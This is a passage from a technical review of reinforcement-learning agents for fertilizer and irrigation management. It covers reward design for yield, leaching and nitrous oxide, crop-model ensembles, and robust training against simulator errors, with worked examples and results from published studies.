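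The gain could also fall in the corrected version because the policy encounters a stunted crop unlike any in its training and responds badly. To rule this out, the researchers could record the agent's actions in the faulty version and replay the same schedule in the corrected one, with the same weather. Any remaining difference would come from the oxygen equation, because the agent could no longer react to its observations.

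Two further comparisons would help identify the cause. The researchers could train a second agent in the corrected version. If it irrigated much less than the first, the missing equation would explain the overwatering. They could also create a version that overstates all yields by the same percentage, with the same average error on ordinary farms as the faulty version. An agent trained there should lose much less when tested in the corrected version, because that error affects all practices alike.

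Only measurements from real waterlogged crops could show how accurate the corrected version is, but the simulations would take little computing time. Kaushik and colleagues trained their wheat policy for about a million simulated days in 2 hours and 44 minutes on an Apple M2 Pro processor. At that speed, ten training runs in each version would take about 55 hours.

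## What happens when the reward counts only yield

An agent rewarded only for yield has no reason to save fertilizer or to keep nitrate out of groundwater, however accurate its simulator is. Researchers therefore usually subtract some costs. Over a season, the usual reward adds up to

w1 × yield − w2 × nitrogen − w3 × water − w4 × leaching.

The weight w1 is the value of a kilogram of grain, and w2 and w3 are the prices of nitrogen and water. The last weight, w4, is a charge for each kilogram of nitrogen that leaches as nitrate. Farmers don't normally pay this charge, so the developer has to choose the amount.

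Only the ratios between the weights affect what the agent does, because doubling all four doubles every policy's reward and leaves the ranking unchanged. The costs can therefore be expressed in grain. At the prices in the Florida maize study, a kilogram of nitrogen costs as much as 5 kg of grain, so another kilogram is worth applying only if the simulator predicts at least 5 kg more grain. If w2, w3 and w4 are all zero, any predicted gain in yield raises the reward, however much fertilizer it takes.

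### A worked example

Suppose a field's yield in kilograms per hectare depends on the nitrogen applied, N, as follows:

yield = 6,000 + 40N − 0.1N²

Grain sells for $0.158 per kilogram and nitrogen costs $0.79 per kilogram. When a field receives N kg of nitrogen per hectare, 0.001N² kg per hectare leaches. The simulator predicts yield correctly. The table shows the nitrogen dose an agent would choose under each reward.

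| Reward | Nitrogen (kg/ha) | Yield (kg/ha) | Profit ($/ha) | True leaching (kg/ha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yield alone | 200 | 10,000 | 1,422 | 40.0 |
| Profit | 175 | 9,938 | 1,432 | 30.6 |
| Profit minus $5 per kg leached | 133 | 9,550 | 1,404 | 17.7 |
| The same, but the simulator halves leaching | 151 | 9,761 | 1,423 | 22.8 |

When the reward counts only yield, the agent stops at 200 kg of nitrogen because more would reduce the harvest. A profit reward, which also counts the price of nitrogen, lowers the dose to 175 kg, where one more kilogram of nitrogen adds 5 kg of grain. Adding a charge for leaching lowers the dose to about 133 kg. Compared with the profit reward, the lower dose costs the farmer $28 and prevents 13 kg of leaching.

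In the last row, the simulator calculates only half of the true leaching. In an earlier example, an 11 percent error in simulated evapotranspiration was enough to cause this. The agent now applies about 151 kg and achieves only 60 percent of the reduction the developer intended. If the simulator calculated no leaching, the agent would return to 175 kg.

A developer who knew that the simulator always underestimated leaching by half could double the charge and get the intended dose. But the size of the error may vary with the soil and the weather. A constant error, such as missing 10 kg of leaching at every dose, would leave the agent's choice at 133 kg.

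The yield-only agent in this example stops at a fairly reasonable dose only because yield eventually falls as the dose rises. For the Florida agent with free nitrogen, DSSAT simulated no such decline, even at a dose of nearly 20 tonnes per hectare.

### Charging for leached nitrate

That free-nitrogen reward was one of five that Tao and colleagues compared in 2022. Three others were profit at normal prices, profit with free water, and profit with the price of nitrogen doubled. The fifth added a penalty for leaching. Its weights were 0.2 for grain, 5 for leaching and 1 for each of the other two terms, so each kilogram leached cancelled the reward for 25 kg of grain. The table shows the results in Florida.

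| Reward or plan | Nitrogen (kg/ha) | Water (L/m²) | Yield (kg/ha) | Leaching (kg/ha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growers' guide | 360 | 394 | 10,772 | 213 |
| Profit | 200 | 120 | 10,852 | 36 |
| Profit, free water | 200 | 732 | 11,244 | 59 |
| Profit, free nitrogen | 19,920 | 108 | 10,865 | 6,205 |
| Profit, nitrogen price doubled | 160 | 102 | 10,358 | 35 |
| With a leaching charge | 200 | 138 | 10,926 | 39 |

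The profit reward has no term for leaching, but the policy trained on it leached 83 percent less than the growers' guide because it used less nitrogen and water. Adding a leaching charge to the reward did not reduce leaching further: the policy trained with the charge leached 39 kg, compared with 36 kg under the profit policy. Even on the reward that included the charge, it scored slightly lower than the profit policy (1,651 against 1,673), so training had not found the best policy for that reward. The researchers evaluated one selected policy for each reward, so small differences between policies may be due to chance.

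The price of water also affects leaching. When water was free, the agent applied the same 200 kg of nitrogen but six times as much water as under the profit reward, and leaching rose from 36 kg to 59 kg. In Zaragoza, Spain, the study's other location, the profit policy leached nothing in simulation, so a charge could not have reduced leaching.

Leaching was also close to zero in simulations of rain-fed maize in Iowa. *Learning-based agricultural management in partially observable environments subject to climate variability*, a 2024 preprint that appeared in *Scientific Reports* in June 2026, charged five times the price of nitrogen for each kilogram leached. With 1999 weather, the best policies applied 180 kg of nitrogen per hectare and leached 0.12 kg, while an expert's plan applied 224 kg and leached 0.26 kg for almost the same yield. At that year's weights, the charge on 0.12 kg was about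 23 cents, out of a total reward of $584. The 44 kg of fertilizer saved was worth about $17, so the price of nitrogen was a much stronger incentive to apply less than the leaching charge was.

The researchers then varied the leaching charge from zero to 50 times the price of nitrogen. At higher charges, the agent applied the same total amount of nitrogen but moved its applications away from rainy days, which reduced leaching.

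Another result from the same study suggests that a leaching penalty may capture little of the nitrogen actually lost. A policy that could observe only ten variables, with no memory of earlier days, applied 560 kg of nitrogen, but DSSAT calculated just 0.20 kg of leaching. The simulated season ended at harvest, so any nitrogen that leached during the following winter would not have reduced the agent's reward. The researchers also warn that DSSAT may understate leaching in their driest scenarios, partly because real rain can run down through cracks in dry soil.

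### Adding nitrous oxide

Reducing one kind of pollution can increase another. Gym-DSSAT does not report nitrous oxide, so for *Reinforcement Learning-Based Agricultural Fertilization and Irrigation Considering N2O Emissions* (2025), Wang, Xiao and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate it, using 919 field measurements from Michigan. The network used recent rainfall, air temperature and days since fertilization, and it explained about 65 percent of the variation in the test measurements.

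All the measurements came from fields that had received 170 kg of nitrogen per hectare, so they could not show how the dose affects emissions. The researchers took that effect from an earlier study's formula, in which each additional 10 kg of nitrogen raises emissions by about 8 percent. So when the agent changes the dose, the predicted emissions depend on a formula that could not be tested against the Michigan data.

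The reward subtracted as much as 150 kg of grain for each kilogram of nitrate leached and 500 kg for each kilogram of nitrous oxide emitted. The researchers trained one policy with only the leaching penalty, one with only the nitrous oxide penalty and one with both, and ran each in the 2012 season.

| Charges in the reward | Yield (kg/ha) | Nitrogen (kg/ha) | Water (L/m²) | Leaching (kg/ha) | Nitrous oxide (kg/ha) |
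|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaching | 11,190 | 140 | 310 | 0.0009 | 0.314 |
| Nitrous oxide | 10,549 | 140 | 270 | 0.21 | 0.223 |
| Both | 11,305 | 180 | 300 | 0.175 | 0.251 |

The policy trained with only a leaching charge had the highest nitrous oxide emissions, and the one trained with only a nitrous oxide charge leached the most. Wang and colleagues explain that nitrous oxide emissions depend strongly on soil moisture, whereas leaching depends mainly on excess nitrogen and drainage. This explanation is plausible, but the results are weak evidence for it. Based on the figures in the table, the leaching-only policy would score about 1,307 points on the combined reward, more than the 1,272 scored by the policy trained on that reward. As in Florida, training did not find the best policy, so the differences in pollution could partly reflect where each training run happened to end.

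The researchers also built a version of the network that predicts a range of emissions instead of a single figure. Its 95 percent ranges contained 93.7 percent of the test measurements, but they were wide when emissions peaked. The reward included a penalty for the estimated emissions but none for the uncertainty of the estimate.

Wang and colleagues used this version to study warmer and drier weather. For each change in temperature, they compared a policy trained on 2012 weather with one retrained for the new conditions. The retrained policies used much less nitrogen and water, and less nitrate leached, but nitrous oxide emissions were about 0.1 kg per hectare higher. The researchers had not expected this increase and attribute it partly to the reward. An extra 0.1 kg lowers the reward by 10 points, less than 1 percent of the total in the 2012 season, so gains elsewhere in the reward easily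 outweigh it.

### Rewarding nitrogen use efficiency

An agent that minimizes losses within a single season can still harm the soil. A crop that removes more nitrogen than the farmer supplies depletes the soil's reserves, a process agronomists call soil mining. In *Adaptive fertilizer management for optimizing nitrogen use efficiency with constrained reinforcement learning*, Baja, Kallenberg and colleagues (2025) designed a reward to prevent both waste and soil mining. They trained agents on winter wheat in the Netherlands, using WOFOST with a detailed model of soil nitrogen.

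Nitrogen use efficiency is the nitrogen in the harvested grain divided by the nitrogen supplied in fertilizer, seed and deposition from the air. The study's target range was 0.5 to 0.9, because lower values indicate waste and higher ones a risk of soil mining. The nitrogen surplus is the amount supplied minus the amount in the grain, and the researchers aimed for 0 to 40 kg per hectare. Their reward, calculated at harvest, was

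efficiency score × surplus score + yield bonus.

Each score is 1 inside its target range and falls gradually outside it. The yield bonus usually lies between 0 and 1, and the agent receives it only if both scores are exactly 1.

The table compares this reward with three others and with two fertilizer plans. The relative-yield reward is the yield gained over an unfertilized crop, minus 10 kg of grain for each kilogram of nitrogen. The yield-minus-loss reward uses the same weights for yield, nitrogen and leaching as the fifth reward in the Florida study. The best possible schedule was calculated with full knowledge of each season's weather. All figures are medians over 39 years of past weather, and nitrogen loss includes leaching and gases.

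| Reward or plan | Fertilizer (kg/ha) | Yield (t/ha) | Efficiency | Surplus (kg/ha) | Nitrogen loss (kg/ha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency reward | 190 | 9.43 | 0.87 | 27 | 43 |
| Relative yield | 210 | 9.61 | 0.79 | 50 | 48 |
| Yield minus loss | 140 | 9.05 | 1.07 | −11 | 35 |
| Profit | 290 | 9.93 | 0.61 | 120 | 46 |
| Standard practice | 220 | 9.61 | 0.78 | 53 | 45 |
| Best possible schedule | 202 | 9.73 | 0.83 | 40 | 38 |

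The agent with the yield-minus-loss reward had the lowest nitrogen losses, but its crop removed 11 kg more nitrogen than it received. The reward covered one season and did not count the nitrogen left in the soil, so the agent gained nothing by preserving it.

The profit agent applied 70 kg more fertilizer than standard practice for the same median profit. One reason is that nitrogen was cheap in this study. A kilogram cost as much as 1.1 kg of wheat, compared with 5 kg of maize in the Florida study. In the worked example, lowering the nitrogen price to 1.1 kg of grain would raise the profit-maximizing dose from 175 kg to 194 kg, close to the dose that maximizes yield. The relative-yield agent's reward also had no environmental term, but it deducted much more for nitrogen, which brought the agent close to standard practice.

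The profit agent's surplus was more than twice that of standard practice, but its simulated losses were nearly the same. Baja and colleagues explain that some of the surplus is in the plant's leaves and stems, because the surplus calculation does not subtract what they contain. A charge for losses during the season would therefore have done little to discourage the extra fertilizer, while a charge for surplus would have strongly discouraged it.

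The efficiency agent used 30 kg less fertilizer than standard practice and reduced the surplus by 27 kg. But its nitrogen losses fell by only about 4 kg, which could easily be chance. It also exceeded the upper limit for efficiency in 10 of the 39 years, while standard practice never left the efficiency range. The agent's median reward was 0.99, compared with 2.05 for the best possible schedule, so in a typical season it narrowly missed a target and lost the yield bonus.

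The bonus makes the reward change abruptly at the edge of the target range. With a surplus of 40 kg and a good harvest, an agent can earn about 2 points, but with 41 kg it earns 0.99. The best possible schedule had a median surplus of 39.9 kg, just inside the limit. A small error in the simulated nitrogen content of the grain would be enough to put such a schedule over the limit on a real farm.

In early experiments, agents exploited the efficiency target by fertilizing just before harvest. Suppose the grain contains 150 kg of nitrogen and the field has received only 130 kg. The efficiency is 1.15 and the surplus is −20 kg, so both miss their targets. If the agent applies another 40 kg the day before harvest, the efficiency falls to 0.88 and the surplus rises to 20 kg. Both are now within range, although the added fertilizer hasn't helped the crop. This is a fault in the reward, since a perfect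 simulator would give the same figures.

Baja and colleagues stopped this behavior by limiting the agent to four applications a season, all between emergence and flowering. Whenever the agent broke a rule during training, the algorithm raised the penalty for breaking it. For the agents with the other three rewards, they also tried to limit efficiency and surplus this way, but it didn't work well, and the profit agent still had a surplus of 120 kg. They found that the network that predicted violations of these limits was inaccurate. The printed formulas also penalize the agent inside the target ranges instead of outside them. This may be a misprint, but if the code did the same, the failure is only weak evidence that such limits can't work.

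The efficiency agent, trained on a single silty loam, adapted poorly to other soil textures. Its median fertilizer use was 190 kg on every soil the researchers tested. On coarse, sandy soil, its yield fell to 7.73 tonnes and its surplus rose to 55 kg, above the target. It still lost slightly less nitrogen than standard practice, 96 kg against 101 kg, but harvested 0.8 tonnes less. On fine clay, the median surplus met the target but was much less certain than on the original soil. The researchers suggest training on a wide range of soils.

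### Agents that can read a new objective

A language model can sometimes follow an objective that its training reward left out. Gui and colleagues tested this in AgriManager, where the prompt states the objective. They trained some policies on maize yield alone and others on a mixture of yield, profit and saving water. They tested both kinds on all three objectives and on a fourth that neither had trained on, which penalized excess fertilizer and nutrients left in the soil.

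With reasoning, the policies trained only on yield beat the untrained language model on all four objectives in each of three training runs. Training on the mixture helped a little more on three of the four objectives. On a scale where doing nothing scores 0 and a scripted plan scores 1, the trained policies averaged between 3.9 and 6.2.

| Objective in the prompt | Average advantage of mixed training over yield-only training |
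|---|---|
| Yield | −0.17 |
| Profit | +0.67 |
| Saving water | +0.55 |
| Limiting nutrients | +0.55 |

The mixed policy's advantage on the nutrient objective comes almost entirely from one pair of training runs, in which it scored 5.21 and the yield-only policy scored 3.54. In the other two pairs, the scores differed by 0.04 in one direction or the other.

When the model answered without reasoning, yield-only training did better on average than mixed training on all four objectives. Two of the three mixed policies learned to do almost nothing. The yield reward does not penalize fertilizer or water use, so it gives an agent less incentive to settle on doing nothing.

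These results do not justify a yield-only reward for an ordinary neural network. Its numerical inputs do not include the farmer's new goal of saving water, so, as Gui and colleagues point out, it continues to maximize its training reward. The language model receives the new objective as text, and it already encoded some knowledge of farming before this training. On the water objective, the untrained model scored 5.09 and the yield-only policies averaged 5.69, so most of that score did not come from training on yield.

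The four objectives also overlap, since all of them reward a good harvest. The water objective, for instance, includes a penalty that grows quickly when yield falls below 80 percent of a reference level. A policy could therefore score fairly well on all four even if the prompt had little effect on its decisions. To test this, one could give the yield-only policy its usual yield prompt and score the result on the nutrient objective. If the score were about the same as with the nutrient prompt, the model would not really be following the new instructions. Even a model that follows instructions perfectly can pursue only the goals written into its prompt, and none of the four objectives includes a penalty for leaching.

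### Surface runoff and phosphorus

None of the rewards described so far penalizes nutrient loss in surface runoff. The Florida agent could observe each day's runoff in millimeters of water, but none of its five rewards included runoff. A leaching penalty is a poor substitute because water that runs off doesn't drain through the soil, so a storm with more runoff may cause less simulated leaching, even if it carries fertilizer into a stream. WOFOSTGym comes closer to penalizing runoff, because a developer could turn its count of runoff days into a penalty or a limit.

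Some rewards include phosphorus, but only as an input. In AgriManager's WOFOST tasks, a kilogram of phosphorus costs as much as 5.5 kg of grain, and the nutrient objective penalizes applying too much. Neither the cost nor the penalty measures how much phosphorus reaches a river or lake.

A watershed model is a more natural starting point for an agent that has to control runoff. In *A SWAT-based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Crop Management*, Madondo, Azmat and colleagues (2023) built a training environment based on SWAT, the Soil and Water Assessment Tool, which simulates how water and nutrients move through a watershed. The published code, IBM's *SWATgym*, simulates crop growth, hydrology and nutrient cycles each day. But simulating runoff doesn't restrain an agent unless the reward or a limit refers to runoff. Baja and colleagues list this study among those that emphasize yield or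 profit.

Rewarding only lower runoff creates the opposite problem, because food production doesn't count toward the reward. In *Reinforcement Learning for Sociohydrology* (2024), an agent that could change how each part of a landscape was used converted most of the farmland, forest, grassland and barren land to wetland. Wetlands do reduce runoff downstream, so the simulated benefit may be real. The researchers suggest preventing changes to some areas and accounting for the cost of conversion.

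### Charges and limits

A developer can set a limit on nitrogen losses instead of subtracting a penalty from the reward for each kilogram lost. A hard limit rules out any policy that exceeds it, while a probabilistic limit allows a small chance of exceeding it, such as one year in ten. With a limit, the developer doesn't have to put a price on pollution, and the rule is closer to a legal standard.

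To compare a charge with a hard limit in the worked example, suppose that leaching is 0.0005N² in dry years and 0.0015N² in wet years. Each kind of year occurs half the time, so the average is still 0.001N², and the agent must choose the dose before the weather is known. With a charge of $5 per kilogram leached, the agent still applies 133 kg, and about 9 kg leaches in dry years and 27 kg in wet ones. A hard limit of 20 kg on leaching in any year caps the dose at about 115 kg and reduces the average profit from $1,404 to $1,376.

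A fixed fine for exceeding the limit has a more abrupt effect. Without any restriction, the agent applies 175 kg, which exceeds the limit in wet years and earns $56 more than the 115 kg that would always comply. Half of all years are wet, so a fine of less than $112 costs less on average than complying, and the agent still applies 175 kg. With any larger fine, it switches to 115 kg and complies every year.

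Gleason, Schmid and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization of precision fertilizer management to reduce nitrogen pollution*, used a fine of this kind to study how profit depends on the risk of breaking a limit. Their program chose when to fertilize and how much to apply, based on soil nitrogen, soil water and weather predictions. It maximized

expected profit − fine × probability of exceeding the nitrogen-loss limit.

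The researchers repeated the calculation with different fines and found the highest profit possible at each level of risk. A regulator or farmer can then choose an acceptable risk instead of guessing the right fine per kilogram. More frequent soil measurements and fertilizer applications reduced the risk without lowering profit. The conference abstract gives no figures for this improvement.

Limits and charges both depend on the simulator, but limits can be more sensitive to its errors. If the simulator in the example predicts half the real leaching in both kinds of year, an agent with a hard limit of 20 kg applies 163 kg, and real leaching in wet years is 40 kg, twice the limit. Average leaching is also double what it would be with an accurate simulator. With the $5 charge, the same error raises average leaching by only 29 percent. The effects differ because an agent under a limit adds fertilizer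 until simulated leaching reaches that limit, while an agent that pays a charge stops once more fertilizer is no longer worth the cost.

A cap on fertilizer avoids this problem, because an agent can count what it applies without simulating leaching. But a cap on the total does not prevent bad timing. On sandy soil in the Dutch study, the best possible schedule applied 181 kg of nitrogen and lost 59 kg. The efficiency agent applied only 9 kg more but lost 96 kg.

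## Which ensemble and robust training methods help

When the simulator predicts the wrong harvest, developers can combine several crop models or train a policy that still works if the simulator is somewhat wrong. Changing the reward does not help with this problem. Which of the two methods helps depends on whether the error is in a parameter or in a missing process, and on whether the other models share it.

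### Why averages often beat single models

A multi-model ensemble is a group of models run on the same inputs. *Lessons from climate modeling on the design and use of ensembles* (Wallach, Mearns and colleagues, 2016) reports that the group's average or median often matches field measurements better than the best single model does, citing, among other comparisons, a 2015 study of wheat models by Martre and colleagues. *Application of crop growth models in crop yield assessment*, a 2026 review, describes ensembles as widely used to predict yields and assess the effects of climate change.

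Averages do well because some errors cancel. Suppose one model overstates a field's yield by 600 kg per hectare and another understates it by 400 kg. Their average is 100 kg too high. In a second field, the same models are 200 kg too high and 400 kg too low, so their average is 100 kg too low. Over both fields, the better model is typically wrong by 400 kg and the average by only 100 kg. For any set of models and any one field,

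(error of the average)² = average of the models' squared errors − variance among the models.

In the first field this is 260,000 − 250,000 = 10,000, the square of 100. The squared error of the average therefore never exceeds the models' mean squared error. In a particular field, the average can still be less accurate than the best model, and averaging models that all give the same answer does not reduce the error.

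Adding more models soon stops helping if their errors are correlated. If each model is unbiased with a typical error of σ, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, then the typical error of the average of n models is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

With σ = 1,000 kg and ρ = 0.5, the average of eight models is typically wrong by 750 kg and the average of 27 by 720 kg. The error stays above 707 kg no matter how many models are added. Martre and colleagues similarly found that using more than eight of their 27 wheat models did not significantly improve accuracy.

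A correlation (ρ) of 0.5 between model errors follows from one of two hypotheses in climate research about how models relate to reality, which Wallach and colleagues described in 2016. If models scatter independently around the truth, ρ is zero and a large enough ensemble becomes almost exact. If reality behaves like one more draw from the same distribution as the models, ρ is 0.5, because every model's error is measured against the same real outcome. At the time, crop modelers had not studied which hypothesis fits their models better.

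### Errors that survive averaging

An error that every model shares remains in the ensemble average. A wheat experiment in New Zealand provides an example. Farmers in Canterbury usually sow winter wheat between early April and mid-May, and agronomists tested whether sowing in February or March would raise the yield by giving the crop more time to capture light. Some trials also compared densities from 50 to 200 seeds per square meter.

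Dueri, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation of winter wheat response to variable sowing dates and densities*, ran 29 wheat models on 50 combinations of season, sowing date and density. The ensemble simulated growth well under standard sowing but failed under early sowing and high densities. In the field, early-sown wheat lost part of its growth over the winter as side shoots, called tillers, competed for light and died, but the ensemble did not capture this loss. A simulated crop that keeps all its tillers will probably look too productive when sown early, so an agent choosing the sowing date could favor sowing in February even if it trained on all 29 models.

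More calibration data would not necessarily have prevented the failure. The modelers had calibrated on a season that included all four sowing dates and all four densities, but fitting parameters cannot add a process missing from the equations. The models also exaggerated the importance of density, which had a statistically significant effect on simulated yields but not on measured ones. This comparison is weaker evidence because, with 928 simulated yields and only 128 measured ones, it could detect much smaller differences in the simulations.

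It is hard to tell in advance which models share errors. Wallach and colleagues report that crop models with similar equations have not generally produced similar results. They suggest measuring how strongly the models' errors are correlated, as some climate researchers do, and giving less weight to models that tend to be wrong together. But measuring this correlation requires field data, which will not reveal errors that appear only under management practices that haven't been tested in the field.

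### How membership changes a recommendation

The choice of models can also change which practice an ensemble recommends. Rodríguez, Ruiz-Ramos and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Implications of crop model ensemble size and composition for estimates of adaptation*, using 17 sets of wheat simulations for Lleida, in northeastern Spain. An earlier study had used the ensemble's median to recommend ways of adapting to a warmer, drier climate, such as sowing earlier or irrigating at flowering. Rodríguez and colleagues checked whether smaller groups of models would have supported the same advice. Seventeen sets of simulations can form 131,071 different groups.

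They summarized the results in an index of agreement. Apart from a small adjustment for how far the results lie from the threshold, the index is

(N + 1 − S) / N,

where N is the number of models and S is the smallest group size at which every possible group supports the recommendation. If all 12 models in an ensemble predict a higher yield, S is 1 and the index is 1. If groups need at least three members before they all agree, the index is 10/12, or 0.83. If even the full ensemble does not support the recommendation, the index is zero.

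With 2 °C of warming and 10 percent less rain, all 12 models that simulated 40 mm of irrigation at flowering predicted that it would raise the yield. Switching from winter to spring wheat raised the median yield by about 15 percent, but one model predicted a loss. The models agreed more often that a practice would raise the yield than that the gain would be at least 10 percent. After applying the index, Rodríguez and colleagues withdrew some earlier recommendations for fast-maturing spring wheat.

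High agreement among the models does not mean they are likely to be right, because the agreement index cannot distinguish good models from models that share an error. The simulations also applied the same change every year, whereas an agent reacts to each season's weather, so the agent's policy would need its own test of agreement.

When choosing models for an ensemble, the most important question is whether any of them includes the process that the agent might exploit. A developer who picked three of the 23 maize models at random would have a 26 percent chance of getting none of the eight that account for waterlogging. Picking eight at random would lower the chance to 1.3 percent. Reading the models' documentation and choosing two that differ on waterlogging would require fewer models and be more reliable.

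### Correcting an ensemble with measurements

Measurements can sometimes correct an error that averaging does not remove. *Coupled machine learning–ecosystem ensemble models substantially improve predictions of nitrous oxide (N2O)* (Sharma, Basso and colleagues, 2026) combines five crop models, including DSSAT and APSIM, with machine learning. The crop models supply daily estimates of soil nitrogen, moisture, temperature and plant growth, which few sites measure in full. Four machine-learning models use these estimates to predict the day's nitrous oxide emissions, and another model combines their predictions.

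The researchers trained the system on about 12,000 measurements from 13 sites in the United States and tested it on 260 measurements from four other sites. It explained 84 percent of the daily variation at the test sites. A version without the crop models' estimates did nearly as well in cross-validation at the training sites, at 79 percent, but explained only 26 percent at the test sites. The crop models' estimates therefore helped the system predict emissions at new sites, even though such models often miss the peaks in emissions when run alone.

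This arrangement can correct a shared error if the error is consistent. For example, if all five crop models make the soil too dry after rain, the machine-learning models can still learn, from the measurements, that moderately damp simulated soil goes with high emissions, but only for conditions that the measurements cover.

Sharma and colleagues trained their system on data covering 35 management practices, while the Michigan measurements that Wang and colleagues used for their agent covered a single nitrogen dose. A nitrous oxide penalty based on the Sharma system should therefore be more trustworthy. But the four test sites included only five treatments in total, and the system explained just 63 percent of the variation at one site. Sharma and colleagues did not train an agent, and an agent might fertilize in ways that were not tried at any of the 17 sites.

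Machine learning offers less protection when it is trained only on the output of other models. *Underestimation of Future Agricultural Soil N2O Emissions and Abatement Needs* (2026) uses it to reproduce the results of eight nitrous oxide models with less computation, so it also reproduces the errors they share. The paper does compare these estimates with field observations of the share of nitrogen that escapes as nitrous oxide. They typically differed by 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points, which is not small when a common default for that share is 1 percent.

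### Choosing an action when models disagree

In the earlier irrigation example, the optimizer applied 500 mm of water because the simulator left out waterlogging. Suppose the developer adds a second model that is identical except that it includes losses from waterlogging above 300 mm. Both models fit the calibration data, which cover only amounts below 300 mm.

The economist Manski (2026) argues in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* that when the data cannot separate several theories, decision makers can work out what each one predicts and apply a rule for choosing under uncertainty, rather than accept a single theory. He also objects to preferring the simplest theory that fits, because he sees no good reason to think that simpler theories are more often true. In the irrigation example, relying on the simpler model drowns the crop.

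The developer could use any of these rules:

- **Average:** choose the action with the highest average yield across the models.
- **Worst case:** choose the action whose lowest predicted yield is highest.
- **Minimax regret:** for each model, calculate how much yield an action loses compared with the best action in that model, then choose the action whose largest loss is smallest.
- **Disagreement penalty:** subtract a multiple of the standard deviation among the models from their average, then choose the highest result.

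The table shows the choice under each rule and the harvest it would give the farmer in either kind of soil. The penalty in the last row is twice the standard deviation.

| Rule | Irrigation (mm) | Yield if waterlogging occurs (kg/ha) | Yield if the soil drains freely (kg/ha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the model without waterlogging | 500 | 8,500 | 10,500 |
| Average | 357 | 10,133 | 10,296 |
| Worst case | 333 | 10,167 | 10,222 |
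| Minimax regret | 382 | 10,027 | 10,360 |
| Disagreement penalty | 324 | 10,161 | 10,189 |

Every rule avoids most of the damage. The worst-case rule does best in waterlogged soil because the more pessimistic model happens to be right there. Minimax regret allows more irrigation because it also counts the yield that the farmer would lose through needless caution. With two equally weighted models, the mean minus one standard deviation equals the worst case, so a penalty of two standard deviations is more cautious than the worst-case rule.

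The rules differ more when most of the models are wrong. Suppose an ensemble has 23 models and only eight include waterlogging, the same proportion as in the maize comparison. The average is now highest at 373 mm of irrigation, which gives a true yield of 10,072 kg in waterlogged soil. The median is highest at 500 mm, because the 15 models without waterlogging determine it at every level of irrigation. Crop modelers often prefer the median because one badly biased model has little influence on it, but here the same property keeps the losses predicted by the eight correct models from affecting the result.

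The worst-case rule has the opposite weakness, since one bad model can determine the decision. Suppose a third model joins the original two and wrongly starts the waterlogging loss at 100 mm instead of 300. The worst-case rule then gives 167 mm and a harvest of 9,389 kg, while the average gives 250 mm and 9,875 kg. A developer who uses the worst case should therefore screen the models first. Rodríguez and colleagues describe one method, in which experts exclude simulations that contradict what agronomists know about the crop.

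None of the rules helps if every model omits waterlogging. The models would then all predict 10,500 kg at 500 mm, so their standard deviation would be zero and the lowest prediction would equal the highest.

A developer could apply one of these rules to an agent by running the same policy through a season in each model and combining the final rewards. Every model would have to accept the same actions and provide the same readings, which the current interfaces to DSSAT, WOFOST and Cycles do not do. Training on five models as slow as DSSAT would also take about five times as long, or roughly 25 days instead of five for a million seasons on the laptop mentioned earlier.

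### Training on random versions of one model

Domain randomization needs only one crop model. The developer draws new parameter values at random during training, so the agent has to find a policy that works across many versions of the simulator. This could help with the timing of growth stages, since parameter differences explained about 69 percent of the disagreement among the wheat models.

Muratore and colleagues tested the method on two real machines, a plate that tilts to keep a ball at its center and a cart that moves to balance a pole. They trained the policies entirely in simulation. Policies trained with fixed parameters solved the simulated tasks, but on the real machines they succeeded in only two trials with the ball and none with the pole. Policies trained with randomized parameters succeeded in most trials.

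The gap between simulation and reality was larger for the cart. Muratore and colleagues suspect that the simulator left out effects such as wear on a plastic gear. If so, the model's structure was wrong, and randomizing its existing parameters could only partly offset the error.

A parameter range that is too narrow may exclude the real crop, while one that is too wide may lead the agent to learn an overly cautious policy. Drawing each parameter separately can also produce crops that contradict the data. In the earlier example of wheat that flowers after 100 days, two combinations of base temperature and required degree-days fitted perfectly, but mixing them can produce wheat that flowers after 67 days or after 150. Drawing whole combinations that fit the records avoids this. Wallach and colleagues noted in 2016 that studies of uncertainty in crop model parameters did not usually remove unrealistic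 combinations.

As the irrigation example showed, varying the parameters cannot make up for a missing process.

### Knowing when to stop training

Muratore and colleagues also devised a stopping rule that estimates how much better a policy could have been. The true optimality gap of a candidate policy is

best achievable average return − candidate's average return,

where both averages cover all the possible simulators. Nobody can calculate this exactly, so the program estimates it as follows:

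1. Draw a set of random simulators and train a candidate policy on them.
2. Draw several new sets and train a reference policy on each, starting from the candidate.
3. Run the candidate and each reference policy in the simulators on which that reference trained, with the same starting conditions and random noise.
4. Calculate how much more the reference policies earn, along with an upper confidence limit.
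5. Stop if the limit is below a chosen threshold. Otherwise, repeat the process with more simulators.

If the reference policies earn $1,400 per hectare on the simulators they trained on and the candidate earns $1,390 on the same simulators, the estimated gap is $10. Training on those simulators gives the reference policies an advantage, so on average the estimated gap is at least as large as the true one, provided training finds the best policies. The expected difference between the estimated and true gaps is the simulation optimization bias.

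The method is slow. With 10 reference policies and five rounds, a developer would have to train 55 policies. If each took as long as the wheat policy that Kaushik and colleagues trained in under three hours, the total would be more than six days. Training also doesn't always find the best policy. When it doesn't, the candidate can beat a reference policy, which makes the estimate unreliable.

A small gap shows only that the policy should do well in other simulators drawn from the same range. If none of them includes waterlogging, the candidate and reference policies will all apply about 500 mm of water. The estimated gap will be close to zero, so the program will stop training and keep a policy that ruins the crop.

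### Worst-case training and staying near the data

A robust decision process applies the worst-case rule every day. The developer specifies a set of possible outcomes for each state and action, and the program calculates

value of a state = max over actions of [min over possible outcomes of (today's reward + value of the next state)].

This protects the policy against any error within the set. However, the developer must choose the set in advance, which Dann and colleagues consider a serious limitation when the simulator is learned from data. The daily minimum can also be unrealistically harsh. If drainage is uncertain, the calculation may assume that the soil drains fast on the day the agent fertilizes and slowly on the day it irrigates, even though it is the same soil.

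Caution about one error can partly offset another. Suppose the developer of the irrigation simulator is unsure how much grain the first millimeter of water adds, and allows for 8 to 12 kg instead of exactly 10. A farmer who planned for the lowest value would apply 400 mm of water instead of 500 and harvest 9,900 kg instead of 8,500, even though none of the outcomes considered includes waterlogging. This is luck, because the same caution would reduce the harvest if the missing process were a loss from too little water.

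Some researchers instead train a second agent to disrupt the first. Muratore and colleagues warn that a second agent without limits can always create situations in which the first cannot win and so learns nothing. In a crop simulator, if the second agent could cause a killing frost every year, the first would learn to spend nothing on the crop.

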